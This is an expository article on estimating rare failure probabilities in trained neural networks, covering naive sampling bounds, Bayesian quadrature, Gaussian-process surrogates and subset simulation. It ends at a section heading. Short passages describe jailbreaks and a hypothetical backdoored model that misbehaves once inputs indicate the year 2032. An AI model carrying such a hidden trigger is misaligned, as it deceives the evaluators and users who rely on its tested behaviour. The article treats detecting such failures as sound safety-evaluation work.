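# Probabilistic numerics and the estimation of rare failure probabilities in trained neural networks

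## The problem of failures too rare to sample

Probabilistic numerics studies numerical methods that return a probability distribution over the unknown result of a deterministic computation, where conventional methods return a single number. It is usually applied to integrals, linear systems, optimisation and differential equations, which have right answers that a computer can only approximate. The share of inputs on which a trained neural network fails is also such an answer, because the network's weights determine it completely once the input distribution is specified. But when that share is very small, running the network on random inputs does little to reveal it.

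### The failure probability as an integral

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set the problem out formally. There is an input distribution D, a model M that maps each input x to an output, and a property C that equals 1 if the output is bad and 0 otherwise. The failure probability is

p = Pr[C(M(x)) = 1] = ∫ C(M(x)) dD(x),

the average over D of a function whose only values are 0 and 1. For text the integral is a sum over all possible strings, each weighted by its probability. The language models in Wu and Hilton's experiments have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens (words or pieces of words), which allows more than 10¹⁴⁰ strings of thirty tokens, so nobody is going to compute the sum term by term.

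The definition requires M to always give the same output for the same input. A language model gives every candidate next token a number called a logit, and Wu and Hilton always took the token with the highest logit, which removes the random choice that chatbots normally make. Their "bad output" was one designated token. Subtracting the highest logit among the other tokens from that token's logit gives a score, meaning a continuous quantity computed from the network's output, and failure is defined as the score passing a threshold (here zero). Unlike C, which is 0 for every input that doesn't cause a failure, the score measures how close such an input came to causing one.

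Deployed language models usually choose tokens at random, and much recent work studies that case instead. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, hold the prompt fixed and ask how often the random generation goes wrong. The two cases differ little in theory. Hilton (2025) pointed out in a talk, *Low probability estimation*, that counting the random bits as part of the input makes the model deterministic again. The methods still differ in practice, because a language model supplies exact probabilities for its own random choices but not for the prompts that people write.

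### What naive sampling costs

The obvious method is naive sampling, which means drawing N independent inputs from D, running the network on each, and dividing the number of failures by N. This estimate is unbiased, requires no knowledge of the network's internals, and has an error that does not grow with the dimension of the input. Any alternative method has to give up some of these advantages.

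Estimating a small failure probability p by sampling gives a large relative error unless the number of runs, N, is very large. Each run either fails or does not, with variance p(1 − p), so the estimate has standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/N). Dividing by p gives a relative standard error of about 1/√(Np) when p is small. Np is the expected number of failures, so 10% error takes about 100 observed failures, however small p is. At p = 10⁻⁶, that means 10⁸ runs. *SCARCE* (2026), a paper on rare-event methods, gives a matching figure of about 10⁷ forward passes (single runs of the network) for a probability near 10⁻⁵.

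Often the count is zero. The chance of seeing no failures in N runs is (1 − p)ᴺ, and this falls to 5% when p is about 3/N (because −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0). Any failure probability above 3/N would have produced at least one failure with 95% probability or better, so 3/N is a 95% upper confidence bound. The same equation also gives the number of runs needed for a good chance of seeing a single failure:

| Failure probability | Runs for a 95% chance of at least one failure | Runs for 10% relative error |
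| --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻³ | 3 × 10³ | 10⁵ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁶ | 10⁸ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁹ | 10¹¹ |

Published safety evaluations fall near the top of this table. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, cite an evaluation in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini model showed no misgrading in 2,800 rollouts (complete runs on a task). If the rollouts were independent, the upper bound on the misgrading rate is 3/2,800, or roughly one in 930. The result is compatible with a rate of one in 2,000 tasks and with a rate of zero.

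Rare failures also make it hard to tell whether fine-tuning helped. In their own test case, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, to compare secret tokens without the running time revealing anything about the secret. Two thousand rollouts typically produce no failures in either the fine-tuned model or the original, so both get the same bound of 0.15%. It took a few hundred thousand rollouts to determine by direct counting whether the fine-tuning had helped.

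To study this problem, Wu and Hilton picked tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and allowed each estimation method 2¹⁶ (about 65,000) runs of the model. When the failure probability is 10⁻⁶, naive sampling with that many runs finds no failures about 94% of the time, and finding none does not show whether the probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. To get reference values, they ran the models on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs, which was feasible because the largest model had four layers. Even then, a token with probability 10⁻⁹ should appear only about four times, so its reference value has a relative standard error of nearly 50%.

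### Why such small numbers matter

Rare failures matter partly because deployments are so large. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. A failure with probability 10⁻⁶ has a 0.1% chance of appearing in a thousand-query evaluation. According to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI's Adam Fry put ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion in November 2026. If each of them sent one query a week, the same failure would occur about 1,200 times a week, and a one-in-a-billion failure about once. The chance of at least one failure in n queries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to 1 once n is a few times 1/p. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*,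 call such events "eventual certainties".

Whether this is alarming depends on the failure. A thousand badly formatted tables a week is tolerable. The argument has force for behaviour where one occurrence is too many, which is how Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* defines a catastrophic behaviour. (The center is a research group that works on this problem, and both Wu and Hilton wrote their paper there.)

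Input distributions also change. A failure probability depends on both the network and its input distribution, so it can change by many orders of magnitude while the network stays the same. Suppose a network fails exactly when a certain trigger is present, and one input in a billion contains the trigger. Then p = 10⁻⁹. If the trigger later appears in half of all inputs, p is 0.5. An attacker can cause such a shift on purpose, as with jailbreaks, which are prompts crafted to get around a model's safety training. The passage of time can also cause one. Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves normally until its inputs indicate that the year is 2032, and then does something completely different.

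How accurate an estimate needs to be depends on which of these concerns it addresses. For deployment scale, accuracy matters because a tenfold error in p produces a tenfold error in the expected number of failures. For hidden triggers, a rough estimate may be enough. The Alignment Research Center argues that a system that deliberately misbehaves under some conditions would do so far more often than a benign system would by accident, so even an inaccurate estimate could be enough to distinguish the two.

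The weak point of that second argument is the choice of D. If D gives the trigger zero probability, then p is zero and even a perfect estimator will return zero. Hilton suggests randomising whatever the tester does not know. For instance, a tester who cannot guess the next president's name can fill synthetic newspaper articles with random names, so that at least a few of the articles look authentic. The tester still needs a distribution that includes the trigger, but that is easier than finding the trigger itself. Alignment Research Center concedes that this approach will not cover every case, because a model might respond to an input that the testers have no means of producing.

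### Uncertainty about a number that is already determined

Given the weights and D, the failure probability is a fixed number, but we can still put a probability distribution over it. Hennig, Osborne and Girolami (2015) argue in *Probabilistic Numerics and Uncertainty in Computations* that probability also describes epistemic uncertainty, which comes only from missing information and doesn't require the quantity itself to be random. A rule for computing an integral uses finitely many values of the function, while an exact answer would in principle take infinitely many. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré illustrated this kind of uncertainty in 1896 with a table of logarithms. Before looking up an entry, we give a probability of 1/10 that its sixth decimal is a 6, even though we could work out the digit by arithmetic.

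Hennig and colleagues accept that numerical analysis already has error bounds, but find the existing tools limited. Theoretical bounds generally hold only up to an unknown constant. The error estimates that software produces while running are informal checks, used mostly to decide when to stop, and the next stage of a calculation typically cannot use them as probabilities.

The 3/N bound assumes only that the draws are independent, so it holds for any network. The alternative, an epistemic distribution, relies on assumptions about the function, and those can be wrong.

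The assumptions are expressed as a prior, a probability distribution over the functions considered possible before any values are computed. Conditioning the prior on computed values gives the posterior. The most common prior in this field is the Gaussian process, under which the function's values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian. The user specifies it by choosing a mean function and a covariance function, which sets how closely the values at any two points vary together. Conditioning on exact values then takes only linear algebra. Integration is a linear operation, so the posterior for the integral is also Gaussian.

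*A Modern Retrospective on Probabilistic Numerics* (Oates and Sullivan, 2019) describes in detail the oldest case in the literature, which the following small example uses. Suppose we want to integrate an unknown function u from 0 to 1, where u(0) = 0. Let the prior be Brownian motion, a Gaussian process whose paths are continuous but jagged and whose variance at t equals t. Before any evaluation, the integral has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.58. Suppose we then evaluate u and find u(0.5) = 0.8 and u(1) = 0.6. The posterior mean of u joins the known points with straight lines, so the posterior mean of the integral is the area under those lines, 0.55, which is exactly the trapezoidal rule's estimate. The integral's posterior variance is the sum of the cubed gaps between points, divided by 12. This gives 2 × 0.5³/12, or about 0.021, for a standard deviation of 0.14 and a 95% interval from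 0.27 to 0.83.

Two more evaluations, at 0.25 and 0.75, would halve the gaps and reduce the standard deviation to 0.07. In this example, the stated error shrinks like 1/N, where N is the number of evaluations, while the error of naive sampling shrinks like 1/√N. The faster rate is much of the method's appeal, but it applies to a one-dimensional input, and a neural network's input may have thousands of dimensions.

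Because the prior is fixed in advance, the stated error depends only on where the function is evaluated, not on the values 0.8 and 0.6. A function much rougher than Brownian motion would receive the same 0.14. Hennig and colleagues applied a prior for very smooth functions to a rough one and got strongly over-confident error bars. When failures are rare, every computed value may be 0. If the prior is placed directly on the 0/1 function C(M(x)), the posterior mean in an example like this one is then 0, and the spread around it comes from the prior alone. Placing the prior on the score instead provides more information, because the score also measures how close each input came to failing.

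### Origins of probabilistic numerics

In *Calcul des Probabilités*, the same book as the remark about logarithms, Poincaré also wrote an unknown function as a power series with independent, normally distributed coefficients, and asked for its probable value at a new point given its values at n others. In modern terms, he put a Gaussian prior on the function and conditioned it on data, decades before there were computers to use the method.

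Al'bert Sul'din showed in 1959 and 1960 that the trapezoidal rule has the smallest mean squared error when the integrand is a Brownian motion. His output was still a single number. In 1972 Mike Larkin proposed that the output should be the whole posterior distribution, which Oates and Sullivan treat as the defining step. Persi Diaconis repeated Sul'din's observation in 1988 and asked which other classical methods could be recovered in the same way. Oates and Sullivan consider Anthony O'Hagan's 1991 work on integration to be, to some extent, a rediscovery of Larkin's.

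Hennig and colleagues wrote in 2015 that Diaconis may have been the first to connect Gaussian process regression clearly with a classical integration rule, but according to the later history, Sul'din did so almost thirty years earlier. Language barriers and weak computers probably both contributed to the neglect of this early work. The name "probabilistic numerics" dates from a 2012 workshop. In their 2015 paper, which they described as a call to arms, Hennig and colleagues argued for it as a programme covering integration, linear algebra, optimisation and differential equations. The early examples were mostly interpolation and integrals in one variable. Integrating a function of a very high-dimensional input that is 0 almost everywhere and 1 on a tiny, unknown region is a very different problem.

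### Three positions

Researchers in probabilistic numerics would put a prior on the network's score, condition it on a limited number of runs, and read the failure probability and its uncertainty from the posterior. The Alignment Research Center would instead calculate the probability from the network's weights, without having to find an input that fails. Advocates of steered sampling keep running the network, but they push the samples towards failure and correct for this, either by reweighting the samples (importance sampling) or by passing through a series of rising score thresholds (multilevel splitting). Parulekar and Liu apply multilevel splitting to a language model's internal activations.

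These positions differ on five questions. How accurate are the estimates far out in the tail, where there may be no observed failures to learn from? Do a method's stated 95% intervals contain the true value about 95% of the time? Do the breakdowns in integration and interpolation long known to numerical analysts also occur here? How much computing does each method need for a given accuracy? Do results for networks with random weights carry over to trained ones? The last question is especially pressing for calculation from the weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), which studies plain fully connected networks (MLPs), offers good guarantees only for networks at initialisation, before any training.

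## The case for a prior over the network's outputs

Naive sampling records only whether each run of the network failed, and it weights every run equally. The tester also knows which input produced each result and, if there is a score, how close that input came to failing. Researchers in probabilistic numerics argue that an estimator should use this information by placing a prior over the network's outputs. The argument predates modern neural networks and was first made as a criticism of how integrals in general were estimated.

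### O'Hagan's objection to Monte Carlo

Monte Carlo methods estimate a quantity from random samples, and naive sampling is their simplest form. In 1987 Anthony O'Hagan published a paper called "Monte Carlo is Fundamentally Unsound". Rasmussen and Ghahramani summarise his two objections in *Bayesian Monte Carlo*.

One objection to importance sampling is that its estimate depends on the distribution the inputs were drawn from, which is irrelevant once we know the function's values at those inputs. The method draws inputs from a distribution q instead of the target distribution p, and multiplies each value by p/q to correct for this. Suppose we want the average of a function f over the interval from 0 to 1, and we find that f(0.1) = 1 and f(0.9) = 3. If we drew the two points uniformly, the estimate is 2. If we drew the same points from the density q(x) = 2x, the corrected values are 1/0.2 =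 5 and 3/1.8 = 1.67, and the estimate is 3.33, which is larger than either value of f. The estimates differ even though we know the same facts about f in both cases. This violates the likelihood principle, a rule in statistics that only the observed evidence should affect a conclusion.

O'Hagan also objected that the estimate ignores where the points fell. If we draw three points and the third lands exactly on the second, the third evaluation adds no information, yet the plain average counts that value twice. Exact coincidences are rare when inputs are continuous, but random points form clumps, and evaluations within a clump are partly redundant.

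How much these objections matter depends on what the tester assumes. A second evaluation close to the first is redundant if f varies slowly, but not if f can jump anywhere. The 3/N bound relies only on the sampling distribution, which O'Hagan calls irrelevant. So his argument shows that naive sampling wastes what the tester knows about the function, not that it gives wrong answers. That waste can be enormous when each run takes a lot of compute or failures are very rare.

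### Bayesian quadrature

Bayesian quadrature puts a prior on the function being integrated and conditions it on the function's values at chosen points. The derivation is short. The target is I = ∫ f(x)p(x) dx. Give f a Gaussian process prior with mean zero and covariance function k(x, x′), and evaluate it at N points. Let y be the vector of the N values, K the N × N matrix of prior covariances between them, and k(x) the vector of prior covariances between f(x) and each of them. The usual rules for conditioning Gaussian variables give the posterior mean and covariance of f:

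m(x) = k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y

c(x, x′) = k(x, x′) − k(x)ᵀK⁻¹k(x′)

I is linear in f, so its posterior is Gaussian too. Its mean is the integral of m(x) against p, and its variance is the integral of c(x, x′) against p twice, once for each argument. In the first formula only k(x) depends on x, so the integral acts on k(x) alone. With z = ∫ k(x)p(x) dx, the results are

E[I] = zᵀK⁻¹y

Var[I] = ∬ k(x, x′)p(x)p(x′) dx dx′ − zᵀK⁻¹z

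The estimate is a weighted sum of the observed values, with weights K⁻¹z. The vector z measures how strongly each value is related to the integral, and K⁻¹ corrects for overlap between points, so two evaluations that nearly coincide share the weight of one. The distribution that generated the points doesn't appear in the formula. Together, these properties answer both of O'Hagan's objections. In the variance, the double integral is the uncertainty before any evaluation, and zᵀK⁻¹z is how much the evaluations reduce it.

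We can check this on the Brownian-motion example from the previous section, where k(s, t) is the smaller of s and t and the evaluation points are 0.5 and 1. Integrating gives z = (0.375, 0.5), and K⁻¹z gives weights of 0.5 and 0.25. Applied to the values 0.8 and 0.6, these weights give an estimate of 0.55. The variance is 1/3 − 0.3125, or about 0.021. The estimate matches the trapezoidal rule's, and the variance matches the one found before.

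In Persi Diaconis's version of this result, the function's starting value is normally distributed instead of fixed at zero, and a Brownian-motion prior still gives the trapezoidal rule. *Multigrid with rough coefficients and Multiresolution operator decomposition from Hierarchical Information Games* (2015), which restates this version, suggests that numerical analysts paid little attention to such results because treating a known function as random is counterintuitive.

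Advocates use this result to counter the objection that priors introduce arbitrary assumptions. The trapezoidal rule already gives the same answer as a Brownian-motion prior, and the Bayesian version states the assumption explicitly, so people can criticise and replace it. Hennig and colleagues replaced it in their own example because their integrand was much smoother than a typical Brownian path. The estimate converged faster with a prior for smooth functions, though they caution that this is not always the case.

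Other priors take more work because they require computing z. When both p and the covariance function are Gaussian, z has a closed form, which O'Hagan published in 1991. Rasmussen and Ghahramani tested this case on a one-dimensional function. Beyond about ten evaluations, the error of Bayesian quadrature fell much faster than that of plain Monte Carlo on the same points. Bayesian quadrature also beat the best possible importance sampler, which is impractical because building it requires knowing the answer. With very few evaluations, however, Bayesian quadrature occasionally did very badly. The procedure that set the prior's length scale (the distance over which function values stay correlated) sometimes inferred a function that was too smooth, which made the stated variance far too small.

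The win over the ideal importance sampler doesn't carry over to failure probabilities. The function in that test took both positive and negative values, but a failure indicator is never negative. For functions that are never negative, as Rasmussen and Ghahramani point out, the ideal importance sampler has zero variance, so nothing can beat it. For rare failures, the relevant comparison is with importance samplers that people can build in practice.

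*Probabilistic Integration* (2015) lists further advantages that proponents claim. A distribution over an integral can be passed on to later calculations, so uncertainty about a failure probability carries through to a forecast of failures per week. The user can also trace which parts of a computation contribute most to the error and devote more computing to them. A published comment on that paper, *Unreasonable effectiveness of Monte Carlo* (2019), agrees that probabilistic methods have a place in statistical computation and could improve on classical methods where those are weak. It also lists the strengths of classical methods and notes that the computation required by methods based on Gaussian processes grows cubically.

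Ott, Tiemann and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Numerical Integration with Neural Networks*, suggest as a rule of thumb that Monte Carlo is probably the best choice when a very large number of evaluations is feasible, and that Bayesian quadrature is probably better when only a few are. For cases in between, they replace the Gaussian process with a small neural network that approximates the integrand. They construct its last layer so that the small network's integral always equals one of its parameters, and they use the uncertainty about that parameter as the uncertainty about the integral. So the prior need not be a Gaussian process, although nearly all the work on failure probabilities uses one.

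### A prior on the score

Applying Bayesian quadrature directly to the 0/1 function that marks failures would mean modelling that function with a Gaussian process, which describes it poorly. A Gaussian process allows any real value and normally assumes that the function varies about equally everywhere, but a failure indicator is flat except where it jumps between 0 and 1. Rasmussen and Ghahramani met a milder form of this problem with likelihoods, which are never negative and tend to be flat in some regions and steep in others. Their method occasionally returned a negative estimate for a quantity that has to be positive.

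The score is a better target. Call it g(x), and say that the network fails when g(x) is above the threshold u. After n evaluations, the posterior for g(x) at any input is Gaussian with mean mₙ(x) and standard deviation sₙ(x). The chance that input x fails is therefore

πₙ(x) = Φ((mₙ(x) − u)/sₙ(x)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. An input whose predicted score lies three standard deviations below the threshold has a failure chance of Φ(−3), or 0.13%. The estimate of the failure probability is the average of πₙ(x) over the input distribution D. Computing that average takes many evaluations of the surrogate (the cheap fitted model) but no further runs of the network. Dang, Valdebenito and colleagues (2024), in *Response probability distribution estimation of expensive computer simulators*, use half a million surrogate evaluations for it.

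Their paper also derives the posterior variance of the failure probability:

Var = ∬ [Pr(g(x) > u and g(x′) > u) − πₙ(x)πₙ(x′)] dD(x) dD(x′)

The bracket is the covariance between the events "x fails" and "x′ fails". The joint probability inside it comes from a two-dimensional normal distribution, and the calculation has to cover every pair of inputs, which is expensive. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, though, and an event with probability π has standard deviation √(π(1 − π)). Substituting that product splits the double integral into two identical factors:

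Var ≤ (∫ √(πₙ(x)(1 − πₙ(x))) dD(x))²

Computing this bound takes only one pass over the inputs. The bound is tight when all the doubtful inputs would fail or pass together, and loose when their errors would partly cancel. Dang and colleagues stop their algorithm when the square root of the bound is less than 20% of the estimate on two successive checks. They estimate the score's whole distribution, so this condition has to hold at every threshold in the range of interest.

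The failure probability, unlike an ordinary integral of g, is not a linear function of g, so its posterior is not Gaussian. Dang and colleagues note that its exact form is unknown. An interval of two standard deviations either side of the mean is therefore not guaranteed to contain the true value with 95% posterior probability, even if the prior is right. Sorokin and Rao (2023), in *Credible Intervals for Probability of Failure with Gaussian Processes*, derive an interval with a guaranteed posterior probability. They label each input as failing if πₙ(x) is at least one half, and estimate the failure probability as the total probability under D of the inputs labelled as failing. The chance that the label at x is wrong is the smaller of πₙ(x) and 1 − πₙ(x). If ε is the average of that chance over D, Markov's inequality (which limits how often a non-negative quantity can far exceed its mean)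 shows that the estimate plus or minus ε/α contains the true value with posterior probability at least 1 − α.

For a 95% interval, the half-width is 20ε. If the estimate is 10⁻⁶, the interval excludes zero only once ε, the expected share of mislabelled inputs, falls below 5 × 10⁻⁸. Sorokin and Rao's benchmarks didn't test this demanding condition, because their failure probabilities ranged from 0.0074 to 0.5. The actual error in those benchmarks was usually at least ten times smaller than the interval suggested. The guarantee assumes that the network's score is a typical draw from the prior, so how often such intervals contain the true failure probability in practice has to be measured empirically.

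### A worked example

Suppose the input X is a single standard normal number, the score is X itself, and failure means a score above 4. The failure probability is Pr(X > 4), or 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. Naive sampling needs about 3 million runs to estimate it with 10% relative error.

Now suppose the tester doesn't know the score function but believes it is a straight line, g(x) = a + bx, with independent standard normal priors on a and b. This is a Gaussian process with covariance function 1 + xx′. The tester first evaluates the score at x = 0 and gets 0, so a = 0. The slope is still unknown, so at any x the posterior mean is 0, the standard deviation is |x|, and the failure chance is Φ(−4/|x|). The average over the input distribution is 0.0032, about a hundred times the true value, because the posterior still allows for steep slopes. The tester then evaluates the score at x = 1 and gets 1, so b = 1.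 The posterior standard deviation is now zero everywhere, the failure chance is 1 above x = 4 and 0 below it, and the average is the true value, 3.2 × 10⁻⁵.

The strongest argument for the approach is that two evaluations replaced 3 million, although neither came near a failure. Near misses, and even ordinary successes, contain information about the tail if the tester knows how the score behaves between them and the threshold.

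However, the tester needs so few evaluations only because they assume the score is a straight line. Suppose instead that the score equals x up to x = 2 and then rises twice as fast. It now reaches 4 at x = 3, so the true failure probability is 0.00135. The evaluations at 0 and 1 are unchanged, so the tester still reports a probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ with a stated uncertainty of zero, and this estimate is too low by a factor of more than forty.

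Practitioners mostly use more flexible priors, which make the opposite error more likely. Far from any evaluated point, the posterior returns to the prior mean and standard deviation. If these are 0 and 2, an unexplored input has a failure chance of Φ(−2), or 2.3%. If unexplored inputs make up 1% of the input distribution, they add 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ to the estimate, about seven times the true answer. To get a small estimate from a flexible prior, the tester has to choose evaluations that rule out failures efficiently.

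### Choosing the next evaluation

Running the network at random inputs is an inefficient way to estimate the failure probability, because most of those inputs are obviously safe. Wang, Lin and Li (2015), in *Gaussian process surrogates for failure detection*, point out that the failure probability depends only on which side of the threshold each score falls. The surrogate can be badly wrong about the scores in a region, as long as it puts them on the correct side. We should therefore evaluate the network near the boundary between failure and success, especially where the input distribution has substantial weight.

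Stepwise uncertainty reduction turns this into a procedure. Bect, Li and Vazquez (2016), in *Bayesian subset simulation*, use the following version:

1. Compute πₙ(x) from the current surrogate and label x as failing if it is above one half. The chance that the label is wrong is the smaller of πₙ(x) and 1 − πₙ(x).
2. Average that chance over the input distribution. The result is the expected share of mislabelled inputs.
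3. For each candidate x*, work out what this share would be after an evaluation there. The value g(x*) is still unknown, but the surrogate supplies a normal distribution for it, so the algorithm averages over the values it might take.
4. Run the real function at the candidate with the lowest expected share, update the surrogate, and start again.

The look-ahead in step 3 is feasible because the posterior covariance, as in the Brownian-motion example, doesn't depend on the values observed. The algorithm can therefore compute in advance how much an evaluation at x* would reduce the uncertainty at every other input (with the prior's parameters held fixed). Only the shift in the posterior mean is unknown, and it is normally distributed.

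Although the procedure looks only one step ahead, it takes a lot of computation because it repeats the averaging for every candidate. Dang and colleagues use a rule that takes less computation and needs no look-ahead. They evaluate wherever √(πₙ(x)(1 − πₙ(x))) times the input density is largest. That product is each input's contribution to the bound on the standard deviation. Sorokin and Rao instead draw a batch of points at random, with probability proportional to the chance of mislabelling, so that many computers can work at once.

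These rules can disagree about rare failures. For example, one input might have density 10⁻² and failure probability 10⁻⁶, while another has density 10⁻⁶ and failure probability one half. The rule from Dang and colleagues scores them 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁷, so it picks the first input, which is common and almost certainly safe. Weighting by the probability of mislabelling gives 10⁻⁸ and 5 × 10⁻⁷, so it picks the second, which lies on the predicted boundary. The rule from Dang and colleagues explores more, which helps find failure regions that the surrogate does not yet predict, while weighting by mislabelling uses more of the budget on regions already found.

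Wang and colleagues treat the location of the boundary as the unknown. They choose the points whose evaluation is expected to change the probability distribution over the boundary the most, as measured by relative entropy. They prefer this method when engineers want to know which conditions cause failures as well as how often failures happen. The method can also select several points at a time.

### Bayesian subset simulation

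All of these rules involve averages over the input distribution, which the algorithm normally estimates by drawing inputs and evaluating the surrogate on them. When the failure probability is 10⁻⁸, half a million draws will almost certainly include no failing inputs, so sampling with the surrogate has the same problem as sampling with the network. Each surrogate evaluation takes little compute, but 10¹⁰ of them at every step would take too much.

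Bect and colleagues solve this by combining the Gaussian process with subset simulation, a form of multilevel splitting. Ordinary subset simulation starts with a population of inputs drawn from D and sets a first threshold that 10% of them exceed. It copies the inputs above the threshold, moves the copies at random while keeping them above it, and sets a higher threshold that 10% of the new population exceeds. Six stages reach a probability of 10⁻⁶. By their calculation, this takes about 29,700 runs for 10% error, compared with 10⁸ for naive sampling. Nearly all of those runs come from checking whether the moved copies are still above the threshold.

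The Bayesian version uses the surrogate to check whether inputs exceed a threshold. The algorithm first evaluates the real function at a few well-spread points (five per input dimension) and fits a Gaussian process to the results. Each stage then has two parts. First, the algorithm sets the threshold so that the surrogate's estimated probability of exceeding it is one tenth of the previous stage's. It runs the real function at points chosen by stepwise uncertainty reduction for that threshold, adjusting the threshold after each run. These runs stop when the expected share of mislabelled inputs is less than half of the estimated probability of exceeding the threshold. Second, the algorithm reweights, copies and moves the population so that inputs appear in proportion to their density times their chance of exceeding the threshold. This part uses only the surrogate, so even a population of thousands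 requires no runs of the real function.

At the last stage, the algorithm uses the real threshold and a much stricter stopping rule. The final estimate is the product of the ratios between successive stages. The intermediate stages are meant to guide the surrogate and the population gradually into a part of the input space that random draws would almost never reach, not to improve the estimate directly.

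Bect and colleagues tested the method on three standard problems from structural engineering. The last column here is based on the usual rule of 100 expected failures.

| Test problem | Inputs | Failure probability | Naive runs for 10% error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four-branch system | 2 | 5.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.8 × 10¹⁰ |
| Bending of a cantilever beam | 2 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 × 10⁷ |
| Nonlinear oscillator | 6 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 6.6 × 10⁹ |

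On the four-branch system, one run of the algorithm with a population of 1,000 evaluated the real function 61 times. It used ten evaluations for the starting points, 23 in the eight intermediate stages, and 28 in the last stage. With a population of 8,000, the algorithm averaged 63 evaluations per run over a hundred runs, with a relative error of about 10%. If each evaluation took one second, the algorithm would finish in about three minutes, including two minutes for its own calculations. Ordinary subset simulation would need about 19 hours for similar accuracy, and naive sampling would need more than 500 years.

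The method also had consistently lower errors than ordinary subset simulation on the beam and the oscillator for the same number of evaluations. Both problems were easy in that the intermediate stages never needed more than the required minimum of two evaluations each. In all three problems, the bias was negligible compared with the random error. The reference values came from a hundred runs of ordinary subset simulation with ten million inputs each, so the errors are measured against a reliable answer.

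So a Gaussian process can estimate probabilities near 10⁻⁸ from a few dozen evaluations, at least for functions like these. All three are short formulas in two or six variables, and Bect and colleagues attribute the fast convergence to the functions' smoothness, which the prior exploits. They also recommend running the algorithm several times with stricter stopping rules, in case it has missed a separate failure region. That risk is far harder to rule out for a network with thousands of inputs.

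### Systems that contain neural networks

Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) have already applied this approach to a safety-critical neural network in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*. The convolutional network finds the runway in camera images during autonomous landing, and it fails when it does not detect the runway. They describe the work as supplementing the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification process for an autonomous cargo aircraft.

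The images have many pixels, but the search covers only two quantities, the angle of the approach and the distance to the runway. A flight simulator turns each pair into an image for the network. The input distribution is also over these pairs, with the angle normally distributed around 3 degrees and shorter distances more likely than longer ones. Using only two quantities makes the problem small enough for a Gaussian process, but it leaves out whatever they don't describe, such as weather or a different airport.

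The method, Bayesian Safety Validation, picks three inputs in each round: one where the surrogate is most uncertain, one near the predicted failure boundary, and one drawn at random from the predicted failure region. All three choices favour likely inputs, although this preference fades over the rounds for the first two. After 333 rounds, the estimate is the total probability of the points on a fine grid that the surrogate labels as failing. For a deterministic system like this one, the method returns only that number, without an interval.

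Moss and colleagues found 571 failures in 999 evaluations and estimated a failure probability of 5.8 × 10⁻³. Naive sampling would have found about six failures in as many evaluations. The estimate settled after a little over 400 evaluations, but nobody knows the true value, so the test can't show how accurate the estimate is. The failure also isn't especially rare, since naive sampling would need only about 17,000 runs to estimate its probability with 10% relative error.

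The evidence for accuracy comes from three artificial two-input problems with known answers. With 999 evaluations, the relative error was below 1% on all three. In one, failures were so rare that naive sampling produced no estimate within about 250,000 runs. On that problem, fitting the same Gaussian process to evenly spread or uniformly random points gave errors between 26% and 58%, which suggests that most of the benefit came from choosing the points well.

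Another experiment shows the danger of searching too narrowly. The test function had two separate square failure regions, and the search was limited to 90 evaluations. Exploring uncertain areas alone gave an error of 4.4%, and using all three rules together gave 3.6%. Refining the known boundary alone gave an error of 94%, because without exploration the search can use all its evaluations on the first region it finds.

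Moss and colleagues fitted the Gaussian process to 0/1 outcomes because they treated the detector as a system that reports only success or failure. They converted each outcome to a large positive or negative number on the logit scale, then turned the surrogate's predictions back into probabilities. This keeps the predictions between 0 and 1, but 0/1 outcomes don't record how close a success came to failure, which is the information that made the worked example so efficient. The loss is tolerable in two dimensions, where a few hundred points can cover the space, but it would matter much more with many inputs or a tiny failure region.

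A language model has a natural score, the gap between logits that Wu and Hilton used, but its prompts have no pair of coordinates like angle and distance. The tester would need a covariance function to specify how similar two prompts' scores should be, and prompts that differ by one word can produce very different outputs. Rasmussen and Ghahramani also noted that with discrete inputs the sum that replaces the integral may be hard to evaluate. The tester could avoid that sum by sampling prompts and evaluating the surrogate on each, provided that representing a prompt for the surrogate takes less computation than running the model. A tester could also follow the runway study by writing a prompt template with a few adjustable quantities, such as a date or a sum of money, and placing the prior on the score as a function of those quantities. The resulting failure probability would apply only to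 prompts that fit the template.

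## The case for calculating the probability from the weights

The methods in the previous section treat the network as a black box, although the tester usually has its weights. The Alignment Research Center holds that an estimator that uses the weights should do at least as well as one that only observes outputs, and often much better.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, a post from 2025, illustrates the possible gain. Suppose a network fails only when three separate conditions hold at once, each condition holds for one input in a million, and the three are independent. Then the failure probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find a single failure, whereas estimating the three conditions separately takes about 3 million runs. (That budget yields only about one occurrence of each condition. Estimating each to within 10% would take about 300 million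 runs, which is still a tiny fraction of what naive sampling needs.)

The saving depends entirely on the conditions being independent. If two of them always occur together, the failure probability is 10⁻¹², a million times higher than the estimate. So the argument needs a principled way to decide what to treat as independent.

### The presumption of independence

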